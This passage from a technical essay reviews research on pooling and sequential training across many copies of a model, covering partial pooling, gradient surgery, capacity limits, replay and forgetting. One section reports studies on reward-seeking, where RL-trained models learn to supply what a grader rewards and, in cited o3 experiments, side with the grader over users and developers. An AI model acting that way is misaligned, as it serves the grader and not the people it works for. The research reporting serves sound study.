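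If σ² = 100 and τ² = 4, customers within a shop typically differ by about 10 days and shops by about 2. Pooling has the lower expected squared error until each copy has seen 25 customers, when the two methods tie. With 1,000 shops, the errors are as follows.

| Customers per shop | Separate estimates | One pooled estimate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
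| 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

More data or another million copies would barely improve the pooled estimate, because nearly all its error comes from real differences between shops. Pooling of this kind helps most when the copies are inexperienced, and it becomes a handicap as each one learns its own job.

Pooling can also make some shops' estimates worse even when it lowers the average error. A shop is worse off with the pooled estimate if its true value lies more than σ/√n from the overall average. If the shops' values follow a bell curve, this affects about 2.5 per cent of shops when each copy has seen five customers. With 16 customers, pooling still has the lower average error, 4 against 6.25, but about a fifth of the shops would do better using only their own data. This negative transfer can occur even when the model has enough weights and nothing has gone wrong in training.

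Partial pooling uses both sources of information. Each shop's estimate is

w × (its own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

With five customers, w is 1/6, so the estimate relies mostly on data from the other shops. With 100 customers, w is 0.8. When there are many shops, the expected squared error is close to wσ²/n, which is lower than the error of both other methods at every n. Unusual shops can still get worse estimates, but fewer of them do.

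A developer can estimate τ² from the data. The variance of the shops' observed averages is about τ² + σ²/n, and the variance between customers within each shop gives an estimate of σ², so subtracting σ²/n leaves an estimate of τ². This requires knowing which shop each customer belongs to, so a developer who discards those labels when combining the records can compute only the pooled estimate.

The same formula describes a form of training. Let x be a task's value, and minimise

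(n/σ²)(x − own average)² + (1/τ²)(x − overall average)²

The first term penalises poor fit to the task's own data, and the second penalises distance from what all tasks share. The minimum is the partial-pooling estimate. A shared model with a small adapter for each task works roughly this way if training penalises large adapters. A single set of weights can also do this if the prompt identifies the shop and the model has learned how far that shop differs from the rest.

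### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the shop example, pooling misleads because the tasks have different answers. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), by Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe, proves that pooling can be hard even when the best answer is the same for every task.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no classification with N tasks and n labelled examples per task. The learner chooses from a set of classifiers of limited complexity, one of which is best for all the tasks. But the tasks differ in how informative they are about the target, the task on which the learner has to do well. A classifier with low error on an informative task will also have low error on the target, but on an uninformative task, a classifier that does poorly on the target may do almost as well as the best one.

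In many such collections, a learner who knew how informative each task was could reduce its error on the target by adding tasks, even with n fixed. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no algorithm can guarantee this improvement from the datasets alone. A few examples per task may not show which tasks are informative. If the learner uses every task, noise from the uninformative ones can outweigh the information in the rest, and if it uses only the tasks that look informative, it may choose the wrong ones.

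This result concerns worst cases, so an algorithm may still do very well on the tasks that a developer actually has. More examples per task can also help. With only a ranking of the tasks by their closeness to the target, a simple procedure comes close to the best possible result. Sometimes that procedure leaves out distant tasks, even though they share the same best classifier.

The obstacle also disappears when the labels are reliable enough, meaning that the more likely label is always more likely by a clear margin. Up to logarithmic factors, the pooled classifier's excess errors then sum to at most C/n over all N tasks, for some constant C. Because no excess error is negative, the average over the k most informative tasks is at most C/(kn). That is about as good as training on those k tasks alone, so the learner loses little by including the others.

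Partial pooling doesn't contradict the theorem, because it relies on extra information, namely the assumption that all the tasks come from one population with a stable spread. A developer running many copies usually has some information of this kind, such as which customer, tools and grader each record came from, and the theorem is a good reason to keep it. It is less clear how much the guarantee matters for large language models, because a base model has already learned a lot about which tasks resemble each other.

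### Which lessons training selects

In reinforcement learning, the copies' data also changes as they learn, because each update alters what the model tries next. A behaviour that training makes more common produces more attempts to learn from. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, for one training step,

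change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which the step multiplies that attempt's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait gain probability on average. For example, if 20 per cent of attempts open with a plan and a step makes those attempts 10 per cent more likely, the covariance is 0.02 and their frequency rises to 22 per cent.

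A trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it directly. In a simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait correlated with quality also spread, and the Price equation tracked its rise very closely. A trait that no attempt showed at the start could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and supplies it, whatever the task.

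A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. A model can pass each environment with either a trick that works only there or a general strategy that works everywhere. At the start, each trick is 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. There are 1,000 training attempts, split evenly across the environments, and each one multiplies the odds of whatever it reinforces by e^0.01. With one environment, the odds of both the trick and the general strategy grow by a factor of e¹⁰, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. With ten environments, each trick is reinforced in only 100 attempts and its odds grow by a factor of e, while the general strategy is reinforced in all 1,000 and its odds still grow by e¹⁰. The general strategy ends up about eight times as likely as each trick. It finishes ahead when there are at least four environments.

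This assumes that the model tries the general strategy often enough for training to reinforce it, and that a gain in one environment carries over fully to the others. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which reward-seeking can win from an even lower starting probability if the training is diverse enough.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Neither experiment tests the prediction directly, because neither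 varied the number of environments while keeping total compute fixed.

If the prediction is right, pooling will favour lessons that help a little in every task over lessons that matter a lot in only one. Suppose a hundred tasks have equal shares of the training. Checking one's work has a covariance of 0.02 in every task, and so 0.02 on average. A habit that suits one unusual codebase has a covariance of 0.5 there and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.005. The pooled update therefore strengthens the general habit four times as much, although the local one matters 25 times as much where it applies. The model can keep the local habit if it learns to use it only in that codebase, but with the same total compute, it gets a hundredth as many attempts to learn this as it would if trained on that codebase alone.

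Bad habits add up in the same way. If a hundred graders all give slightly higher marks to confident answers, every task trains the model towards overconfidence, whereas one grader's quirk affects only a hundredth of the training. Measuring retained gain won't reveal the problem if the test uses the same graders, because the overconfident model will score well on every task.

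## Controlled experiments: learning many tasks at once

In the 1990s, researchers trained single networks on several tasks, hoping the tasks would help each other. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, Caruana (1994) reported that a network generalised better when it learned related tasks together, and identified five mechanisms behind the gain. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) explained that the tasks share an internal representation, so what the network learns for one task can help it learn the others.

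*ACDL 2026 Lecture* (Di Fatta, 2026) outlines one of Caruana's examples, which concerned pneumonia. A hospital has to estimate a patient's risk of dying before it decides whether to admit them. It knows the patient's age, symptoms and risk factors, but laboratory tests happen only after admission. Caruana therefore used data from past patients to train a network to predict laboratory results, such as white blood cell count, alongside the risk of death. The extra outputs gave the network's shared layer more to learn from, and the hospital could ignore them afterwards.

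It didn't matter whether that network predicted potassium levels well. But in a collective of copies, every task is some copy's job, so worse performance on one task is a loss even if learning that task improves performance on the others.

### Every combination of five tasks

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five vision tasks, including each task alone. They used about 4 million images from scans of some 600 buildings. The tasks were to label the objects in an image, estimate depth, work out which way each surface faces (its normal), find distinctive keypoints and trace edges. The results below are for a small network of about 4 million weights, and a positive figure means the shared network had the lower total loss.

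| Number of tasks in the shared network | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a full-size network for each task | −7.6% | −7.2% | −10.7% | −19.0% |
| Compared with smaller separate networks using the same total compute | −1.2% | +4.2% | +4.9% | +0.3% |

Sharing a network among tasks is a good way to save compute when the finished network runs, but it performs worse than full-size specialists, and the gap is largest with all five tasks. The first row is the relevant one for specialists that start as copies of one model, because they are all full-size.

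Tasks trained in pairs did not benefit equally. Training with surface normal prediction improved all four other tasks, by 1.4 to 12.3 per cent compared with a half-size network for each task. Surface normal prediction did not improve with any partner, and did 11.3 per cent worse when it shared a network with object labelling. Edge detection did 34.6 per cent worse when trained with object labelling, while object labelling did 3.1 per cent better.

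The inner-product rule is symmetric, so it can't predict such a result. But one task can dominate the shared layers over a whole training run. Standley and colleagues used an unweighted average of the losses, and object labelling had a different loss function from the other tasks, so a difference in the scale of the losses may explain some of the damage.

In a larger network, with 16.5 million weights, the average effect of a partner task rose from −1.2 to +13.5 per cent, and object labelling now improved edge detection by 27.8 per cent. The pairwise results for the two network sizes were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Some of the difference may be chance, since each combination had only one network and nobody tuned the training settings. Still, a developer who measured which tasks help each other in the small network would have learned little about the larger one.

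Similarity between tasks was no better a guide. Depth and surface normals both describe three-dimensional shape, and they were the best-matched of the ten pairs in an earlier study of transfer learning, where a network first learns one task and then adapts to another. But when the small network was trained on both together, its performance on them was 0.5 per cent worse on average than when they were trained separately.

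Sharing didn't help more when data was scarce either, although it should have according to the statistical argument for pooling. When Standley and colleagues cut the training set to about 200,000 images, most tasks did worse with a partner task than alone. One possible reason is that every image already had labels for all the tasks, so a partner added labels but no new images. Copies that work for different customers would also bring new inputs, so this result may not apply to them.

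The remedy in this study was to use a few networks instead of one. With enough compute for two and a half networks, the best arrangement put labelling, depth and normals in one network and keypoints, edges and normals in another. These two networks learned normals only because it helped with their other tasks, and a separate half-size network made the final predictions for normals. This arrangement beat both a single large network and five small ones. But each added task doubles the number of possible task combinations, and 20 tasks have more than a million. Developers with many tasks need a test that takes less compute, which is one reason they are interested in gradients.

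### Gradient surgery, step by step

Gradient surgery, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses the gradients to change the update itself. If the inner product of two tasks' gradients is negative, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

which removes the part of g_A that points against g_B. It does the same to g_B, using the original g_A, and adds the results. If the inner product is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone.

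The earlier example with two tasks and two weights had starting gradients of (−2, −1) for A and (1, −1) for B. Their inner product is −1, and their squared lengths are 5 and 2. Surgery gives

new g_A = (−2, −1) + ½ (1, −1) = (−1.5, −1.5)

new g_B = (1, −1) + ⅕ (−2, −1) = (0.6, −1.2)

The sum after surgery is (−0.9, −2.7), compared with (−1, −2) without it. Surgery therefore moves the second weight, on which the tasks agree, 35 per cent further, and the first weight, on which they disagree, 10 per cent less. It also makes the whole step 27 per cent longer, so it acts partly like a higher learning rate.

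Repeating this with very small steps takes the weights to about (0.16, 1), where the loss is 1.69 for A and 0.68 for B. Both are lower than before training, whereas joint training with equal shares raised B's loss. Surgery stops there because the two gradients are exactly opposite, so removing the conflicting part of each leaves nothing. The average loss is 1.18, slightly above the 1.125 that joint training reaches. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses, surgery ends either at the lowest total loss or at a point like this one. They argue that random noise in real gradients makes exact opposition unlikely.

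Their most striking results came from simulated robot manipulation. A single policy trained in the ordinary way failed to learn half of the tasks in a set of 10 and in a set of 50. With gradient surgery, it learned all 10 tasks and about 70 per cent of the larger set. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well, but they needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger.

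On an image benchmark divided into 20 tasks, a single network trained with gradient surgery classified 71 per cent of images correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for independently trained networks. An older design that links the tasks' networks scored 53 per cent. Because sharing methods can differ this much, the quality of each baseline matters as much as the method being tested.

### The tuned plain sum

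Two separate 2022 studies, one by Kurin and colleagues and one by Xin and colleagues, found that a well-tuned plain sum of the tasks' losses matched methods like gradient surgery. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. If task A supplies about 39 per cent of the data, ordinary joint training also ends at (0.16, 1), with the same losses as surgery. Surgery's advantage in this example is that it reaches those weights without anyone having to choose the shares.

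Earlier studies had similar results. Standley and colleagues cite two comparisons of methods for weighting losses, from 2019 and 2020, which found that no method was clearly best and that equal weights did about as well as the others. More recently, Ding and colleagues compared plain joint training with CGPO, which computes a separate update for each task in every batch and then adjusts the learning rate for the affected weights. In reinforcement learning on four tasks, plain joint training averaged 65.6 and CGPO 65.3.

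Cai and colleagues report a much larger benefit from surgery. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics and chat. Surgery on the whole gradient raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 25.9 to 30.1 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.2 for Qwen. But almost nine tenths of Qwen's gain came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 62.5. Its scores on the other two chat benchmarks fell slightly.

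They also took most training settings from earlier work instead of tuning them for the plain mixture. They did vary the mixture, but even with 90 per cent mathematics, Qwen remained behind a mathematics specialist. A poor choice of shares therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, though a better learning rate or a longer run might still reduce it. Surgery clearly beats an ordinary baseline in this experiment, but the 2022 criticism still applies because nobody knows how much of the gap careful tuning would close.

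### Many languages in one model

Languages are a convenient test of how much one model can learn, because a developer can keep adding them without changing the kind of task. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues described a "curse of multilinguality": in a model of fixed size, adding languages at first helps those with little text of their own, but beyond a certain number, performance declines. In 2023, Shaham and colleagues found that larger models and better sampling remove much of the interference between languages in translation.

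How often each language is sampled matters because some languages have far more text than others. A common rule gives a language with n examples a share of training proportional to n^(1/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If one language has a million sentences and another has 10,000, the smaller one gets 1 per cent of the training with T = 1, 9 per cent with T = 2 and 28 per cent with T = 5. A higher temperature keeps the large language from dominating training, but the model then sees the same 10,000 sentences over and over and spends less time on the large language. A poor choice of shares can therefore cause some of what looks like interference.

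The 2025 ATLAS study measured transfer between pairs of languages, much as the vision study did for pairs of tasks. Such measurements could help a developer choose which languages to train together. The vision results are a reason to repeat the measurements at the size of the final model.

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, varied the language of the training examples but not their content. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate 1,630 English examples and fine-tuned four base models on eight languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. The table gives average scores in those languages on reading, science, mathematics and general knowledge.

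| Base model | Before training | Plain joint training | Joint training with balanced languages | Gradient surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

The same lessons improved the Llama models and made the Qwen models slightly worse. The experiment had no specialists trained on one language for comparison, so it can't show that the Qwen result was negative transfer caused by competition between languages. The lessons themselves may be at fault, because Qwen3-4B's reading score fell from 75.5 to 69.8 in the eight training languages and even further, from 83.8 to 76.0, in five languages that were not in the training data.

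Gradient surgery beat balanced joint training by 0.8 to 1.8 points in the training languages and by 0.9 to 1.9 points in the other five. Surgery could not have helped those five by protecting their gradients, because they were not used in training. Perhaps it favours changes that suit all the training languages, and such changes are also more likely to suit a new one.

Measured gradient conflict was a poor predictor of how much gradient surgery would help. The gradients of different languages often conflicted in Llama-3-8B, while in Qwen3-8B they mostly agreed, with occasional sharp conflicts. Yet surgery beat balanced training by similar margins, 1.6 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen.

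### Conflict in parts of the model

The cosine between two tasks' gradients over the whole model can be zero even when the tasks conflict in one part of it. Suppose a model has two modules, the first with one weight and the second with two. Task A's gradient is (3) in the first module and (2, 1) in the second. Task B's is (1) and (−2, 1). The inner product is 3 in the first module and −3 in the second, so the total is zero and whole-model surgery changes nothing. Surgery within the second module changes the sum of its gradients from (0, 2) to (0, 3.2). The weight on which the tasks disagree still doesn't move, but the weight on which they agree moves 60 per cent further.

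Ding and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their joint training run. The overall cosine between mathematics and question answering was near zero, but the two tasks consistently conflicted in some attention and feed-forward modules and agreed in others. They also examined the neurons that both specialists had changed heavily. The mathematics and question-answering changes opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. The code and mathematics changes mostly agreed at every depth, which fits the finding that training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6.

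These local conflicts may not have done much harm. The cosines were small even in the individual modules, and Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint. Joint training also kept most of the specialists' gains.

| Task | Base model | Specialist | Joint training | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 0.91 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 0.82 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 0.55 |
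| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 1.19 |

The last two ratios are rough, because those specialists improved by less than four points and each figure comes from one training run. The two tasks with large gains kept more than four fifths of those gains.

Cai and colleagues tried to exploit local structure by applying surgery to each module separately. With mathematics and chat, this beat whole-model surgery by only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen. On Llama it raised the chat average from 28.5 to 32.8 but lowered the mathematics average from 37.3 to 33.5, below the 34.1 of plain mixing. The advantage was larger when they added instruction following as a third task. Llama then averaged 27.3 with plain mixing, 30.3 with whole-model surgery and 32.6 with modular surgery.

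They also left out one type of module at a time. Leaving out the normalisation weights, which rescale signals inside the network, sharply reduced performance in both mathematics and chat, even though these are a tiny fraction of all weights. The harm from a conflict may therefore depend heavily on where in the network it occurs.

Hoang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether surgery needs to be local. In their models, conflicts occurred mainly in certain layers, often the earliest or latest. They applied surgery and two related methods to single layers, to blocks of 100 million to a billion weights, and to the whole model. For any one method, changing the size of the part it was applied to moved the average score by at most 1.3 points. Local versions scored 0.3 to 0.5 points better on the 4-billion-weight model and no better on the 8-billion-weight model. Their clear advantage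 was that working on one block at a time cut peak memory use by 29 per cent.

If local conflicts hidden by a near-zero total across the whole model were a major cause of negative transfer, whole-model surgery should miss them and do noticeably worse than local surgery. This happened only in the three-task experiment on Llama. Local conflicts do occur, but there is only weak evidence that they cause much of the shortfall against specialists.

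### Capacity as the rival explanation

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoEMB* that a shortage of capacity, rather than conflict, holds the pooled model back. They study embedding models, which turn images, video and text into lists of numbers that a search engine compares to match items. They fine-tuned three base models on image classification alone, on image retrieval alone, and on a full mixture of tasks. The scores below are averages over classification and retrieval.

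| Base model | Specialists | Pooled model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 billion weights | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary, 9 billion weights | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion weights | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always active, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

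Cui and colleagues also measured how much the gradients from ten categories of task conflicted. On a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (exactly opposite gradients), the average was 0.02 and the highest value was 0.11. They concluded that the pooled models mainly lacked capacity, because the gap shrank as the models grew and the gradients hardly conflicted.

The gradient evidence is weaker than it appears, because it covers only gradients at the model's output and at the router, not over all the weights. The output gradients show whether two tasks push the output in opposite directions, but not whether they need incompatible changes in earlier layers. These output gradients are also averages over each category, so conflicts between individual examples may have cancelled out.

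The comparison between model sizes is more persuasive, especially for the two ordinary models, where the gap was about a third smaller in the larger one. But a larger network has both more storage and more directions in which to keep tasks apart, which can reduce conflict, so the smaller gap fits both explanations.

Experts make the two explanations even harder to separate, since a router can send different tasks to different experts. In this model the router mostly separated types of input, such as photographs, documents and text, and made little distinction between tasks that shared an input type. Classification and retrieval of photographs therefore shared many experts, which favours the capacity explanation. But the full mixture also included documents and video, and the router could have kept those from interfering with the photograph tasks. When Cui and colleagues trained the router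 to send conflicting tasks to different experts, the overall score rose only from 69.5 to 69.8.

Adding experts to an ordinary model didn't help at the same compute per token. The researchers copied the feed-forward blocks of the 2-billion-weight model into four experts and trained a new router to choose one for each token. The score was 62.4, the same as without the extra experts, and with 32 experts it fell to 60.3. It rose to 63.1 only when each token used two experts, which doubled the active compute. They suspect there was too little data to train a good router. The experts that worked had learned their roles in the original training. These results suggest that adding weights during fine-tuning isn't enough to fix a model crowded with tasks.

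The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of adapter capacity. Every model in the comparison trained only LoRA adapters of rank 64, which may have run short of capacity before the models themselves did. Raising the rank for both the specialists and the pooled model, on one base model, would test this.

### What a gradient cosine can diagnose

A clearly negative cosine shows that two tasks conflict at the current weights, but not which task will end up worse after a full training run or whether any harm will last. Tasks with a positive cosine can still harm each other, as an experiment on metal alloys shows.

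Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained small networks to predict electrical resistivity, hardness, and whether an alloy forms a glass-like structure. Joint training reduced the share of variation explained from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness, averaged over five runs. Kang attributes the drop to misaligned gradients, which were 66 to 75 degrees apart. But when gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, small steps for one task should have helped the other.

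The weighting of the losses is a plausible cause. Because there were 65 times as many resistivity examples as hardness examples, Kang multiplied the hardness loss by 65. But each loss was already an average over that task's examples in the batch. With random batches of 32, only about 38 per cent would contain any hardness examples, usually just one. In those batches, that one example's error would count 65 times as much as the average error on about 31 resistivity examples. Such large, noisy steps could damage both tasks without any conflict. But surgery raised the hardness result to 0.855, above that of the separate network. Since surgery acts only on negative inner products, some steps must have involved conflicts that the typical angle doesn't reveal.

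A cosine near zero is the hardest to interpret, because noise alone can produce it. A gradient from one batch is the true gradient plus random noise from the choice of examples. The noise in two tasks' gradients is independent, so it doesn't change their inner product on average, but it makes both gradients longer. If a fraction s of each gradient's squared length is signal, then

measured cosine ≈ s × true cosine

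With s = 0.1, a strong conflict of −0.5 appears as −0.05, which most people would call orthogonal. This is especially worrying in reinforcement learning, where a whole attempt may yield only a pass or a fail.

A developer can estimate s by computing the cosine between two separate batches from the same task. Without noise it would be 1, and with noise it is about s. If two batches of mathematics problems have a cosine of 0.1, a cosine of −0.05 between mathematics and question answering is evidence of substantial conflict. If the same-task cosine is 0.9, a cosine of −0.05 between the two tasks means they are close to orthogonal at that point in training.

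Detecting a shortage of capacity requires training models of different sizes on the same tasks and data, then comparing each with new specialists of the same size. Cosines can't detect this shortage, however accurate they are. To distinguish a capacity shortage from interference, the developer could also give each task its own adapter while keeping the total number of trained weights constant. If separate adapters recover the lost performance, the tasks were interfering with each other, because the total capacity hasn't changed.

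The diagnosis matters less to a developer who can choose a larger model. In the embedding experiment, the pooled model with 9 billion weights scored 68.6 despite its own negative transfer, while the 2-billion-weight specialists scored 66.9. Copies that have to combine their lessons in the model they started from can't switch to a larger one.

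## Controlled experiments: learning tasks one after another

Sequential training suits a collective that keeps meeting new tasks, but researchers have known about its main weakness, forgetting, since 1989. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7. When it could answer them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. The network learned the new sums easily but almost immediately began getting the old ones wrong. At first, it even did worse on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

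These sums don't contradict each other, so one network can learn them all if training mixes them. When it learns them one after another, the classic remedies for forgetting are to replay old examples, penalise changes to important weights, and reserve some weights for each task.

### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the earlier example with two weights, task A's gradient is zero when training on A ends, so replay has no effect at first. As training on B moves the weights away from A's optimum, A's gradient grows and pulls them back toward it. If each batch is half A and half B, the weights settle at (0.5, 1), as in joint training.

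A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has its original training data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary web text as a substitute. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a single writing task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, and repeated this for five tasks. They trained only LoRA adapters, which had less than 0.5 per cent as many weights as the model.

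Even so, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the model with 1.5 billion weights and by 20.9 points for the one with 14 billion. The larger model ended up slightly below where the smaller one had started. Adding one passage of web text for each new example cut the average drop across model sizes from 15.4 points to 5.4 and barely affected performance on the new tasks. Adding seven passages per example cut it only slightly further, to 4.9 points. Larger models may not always suffer bigger drops, because Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate using a 3-billion-weight model and kept it for every size.

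### Penalties on change

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during training on the new task. When training on task A ends, the developer records each weight's value aᵢ and estimates its importance Fᵢ. This is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to answers on task A. Training on B then minimises

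L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with an Fᵢ near zero can move freely, while a weight with a large Fᵢ behaves as if a stiff spring held it in place.

The penalty approximates the old task's loss. In the two-weight example, with both importances and λ set to 1, it equals A's loss exactly, and training on B again ends at (0.5, 1). But the method treats each weight separately, which can block harmless changes. In the earlier model with output w + vc, the cue c is 1 on task A and −1 on task B, and training on A leaves w and v both at 1. Lowering w by 0.5 and raising v by 0.5 would solve B without changing the output on A. With importances of 1 and λ = 1, each weight changes by only 1/3, so the output on B reaches −0.67 instead of −1, and the penalty gives A no added protection.

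A developer can instead penalise changes in the model's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions p and q is

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

and equals zero when they agree. Riemer and colleagues added β times the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model to the loss. With β = 0.01, the average loss on the general benchmarks was only 1.2 points, but the improvement on the new tasks shrank from 2.5 points to 1.8. With β = 0.001, the models learned as much as before and lost 8.4 points. Combining this weaker penalty with one replayed passage per example brought the loss down to 2.8 points while the improvement stayed at 2.6.

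### Reserved weights and sparse memory

If each task has weights that no other task may change, the model can't forget. Progressive networks, from 2016, freeze the old network and add new weights for each task. PackNet, from 2018, removes the least useful weights after each task, freezes the rest and trains the next task using the freed weights. Both methods need the task's identity to select the right weights. Progressive networks also grow with each task, while PackNet eventually runs out of free weights.

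In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues describe sparse memory fine-tuning, which chooses which weights to train by content instead of by task. Their language model contains a large table of memory slots, and each token reads only the few slots that match it best. The method compares how often new text reads each slot with how often ordinary pretraining text does. Training then changes only the slots that the new text reads unusually often.

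Lin and colleagues taught the model new facts and then tested it on questions it could already answer. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent after training all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA and by 11 per cent with sparse memory, although it learned the new facts equally well each time. Sparse memory suits facts, which tend to have distinctive wording, but it may suit skills less well, since a habit such as checking one's work applies to almost any text.

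### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In 2025, several groups found that the training method matters as much as any of these remedies. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning steadily weakened them.

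To find out why, they built a small test in which many different answers are correct. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the base network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2 and "7" 0.2. The accurate solution closest to the base network drops "7" and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving "4" 0.75 and "8" 0.25. Its divergence from the base network is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. A network that imitates labels of "8" for every even digit is equally accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

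Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with pass-or-fail rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the starting model. In the digit experiment, how far the trained network diverged from the base network on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. Changes in the weights explained at most 58 per cent. In language models, divergence from the base model explained 71 per cent of the variation.

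The experiment also showed that imitation isn't harmful in itself. When the researchers calculated the closest accurate solution and used it to produce the labels, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Developers can't usually calculate such labels for a language model, but they can train a model to imitate one already trained with reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, this caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

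Two differences could explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning: it trains on the model's own attempts, and it makes bad attempts less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science task. Training only on the model's own successes preserved old abilities about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while training on both good and bad answers written by other models caused as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

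### Fresh attempts and stale records

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one of three tasks, then tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Task in training | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
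|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for diverging from the base model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare attempts with each other also forgot little. The arithmetic puzzles are weak evidence for this, because the simpler algorithm improved scores on them by only 7.5 points and so had less chance to do harm. The general knowledge result is more convincing, since scores rose by 8.6 points without any loss on other tasks.

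The most useful result for a collective is that models forgot less when they trained on answers they had written recently. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions before training began, then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. The smallest Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge, compared with 0.3 with reinforcement learning. Forgetting mostly disappeared when two Qwen models wrote fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data.

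Records that copies collect over weeks are stale in the same way, because training has since changed the weights that produced each answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can learn more safely from its own current attempts than from the experience of other agents. A developer who wants to pool a thousand copies' records could therefore keep the tasks and the graders and have the current model attempt the tasks again. This takes more computing, and it isn't possible when a task involved a customer who has left.

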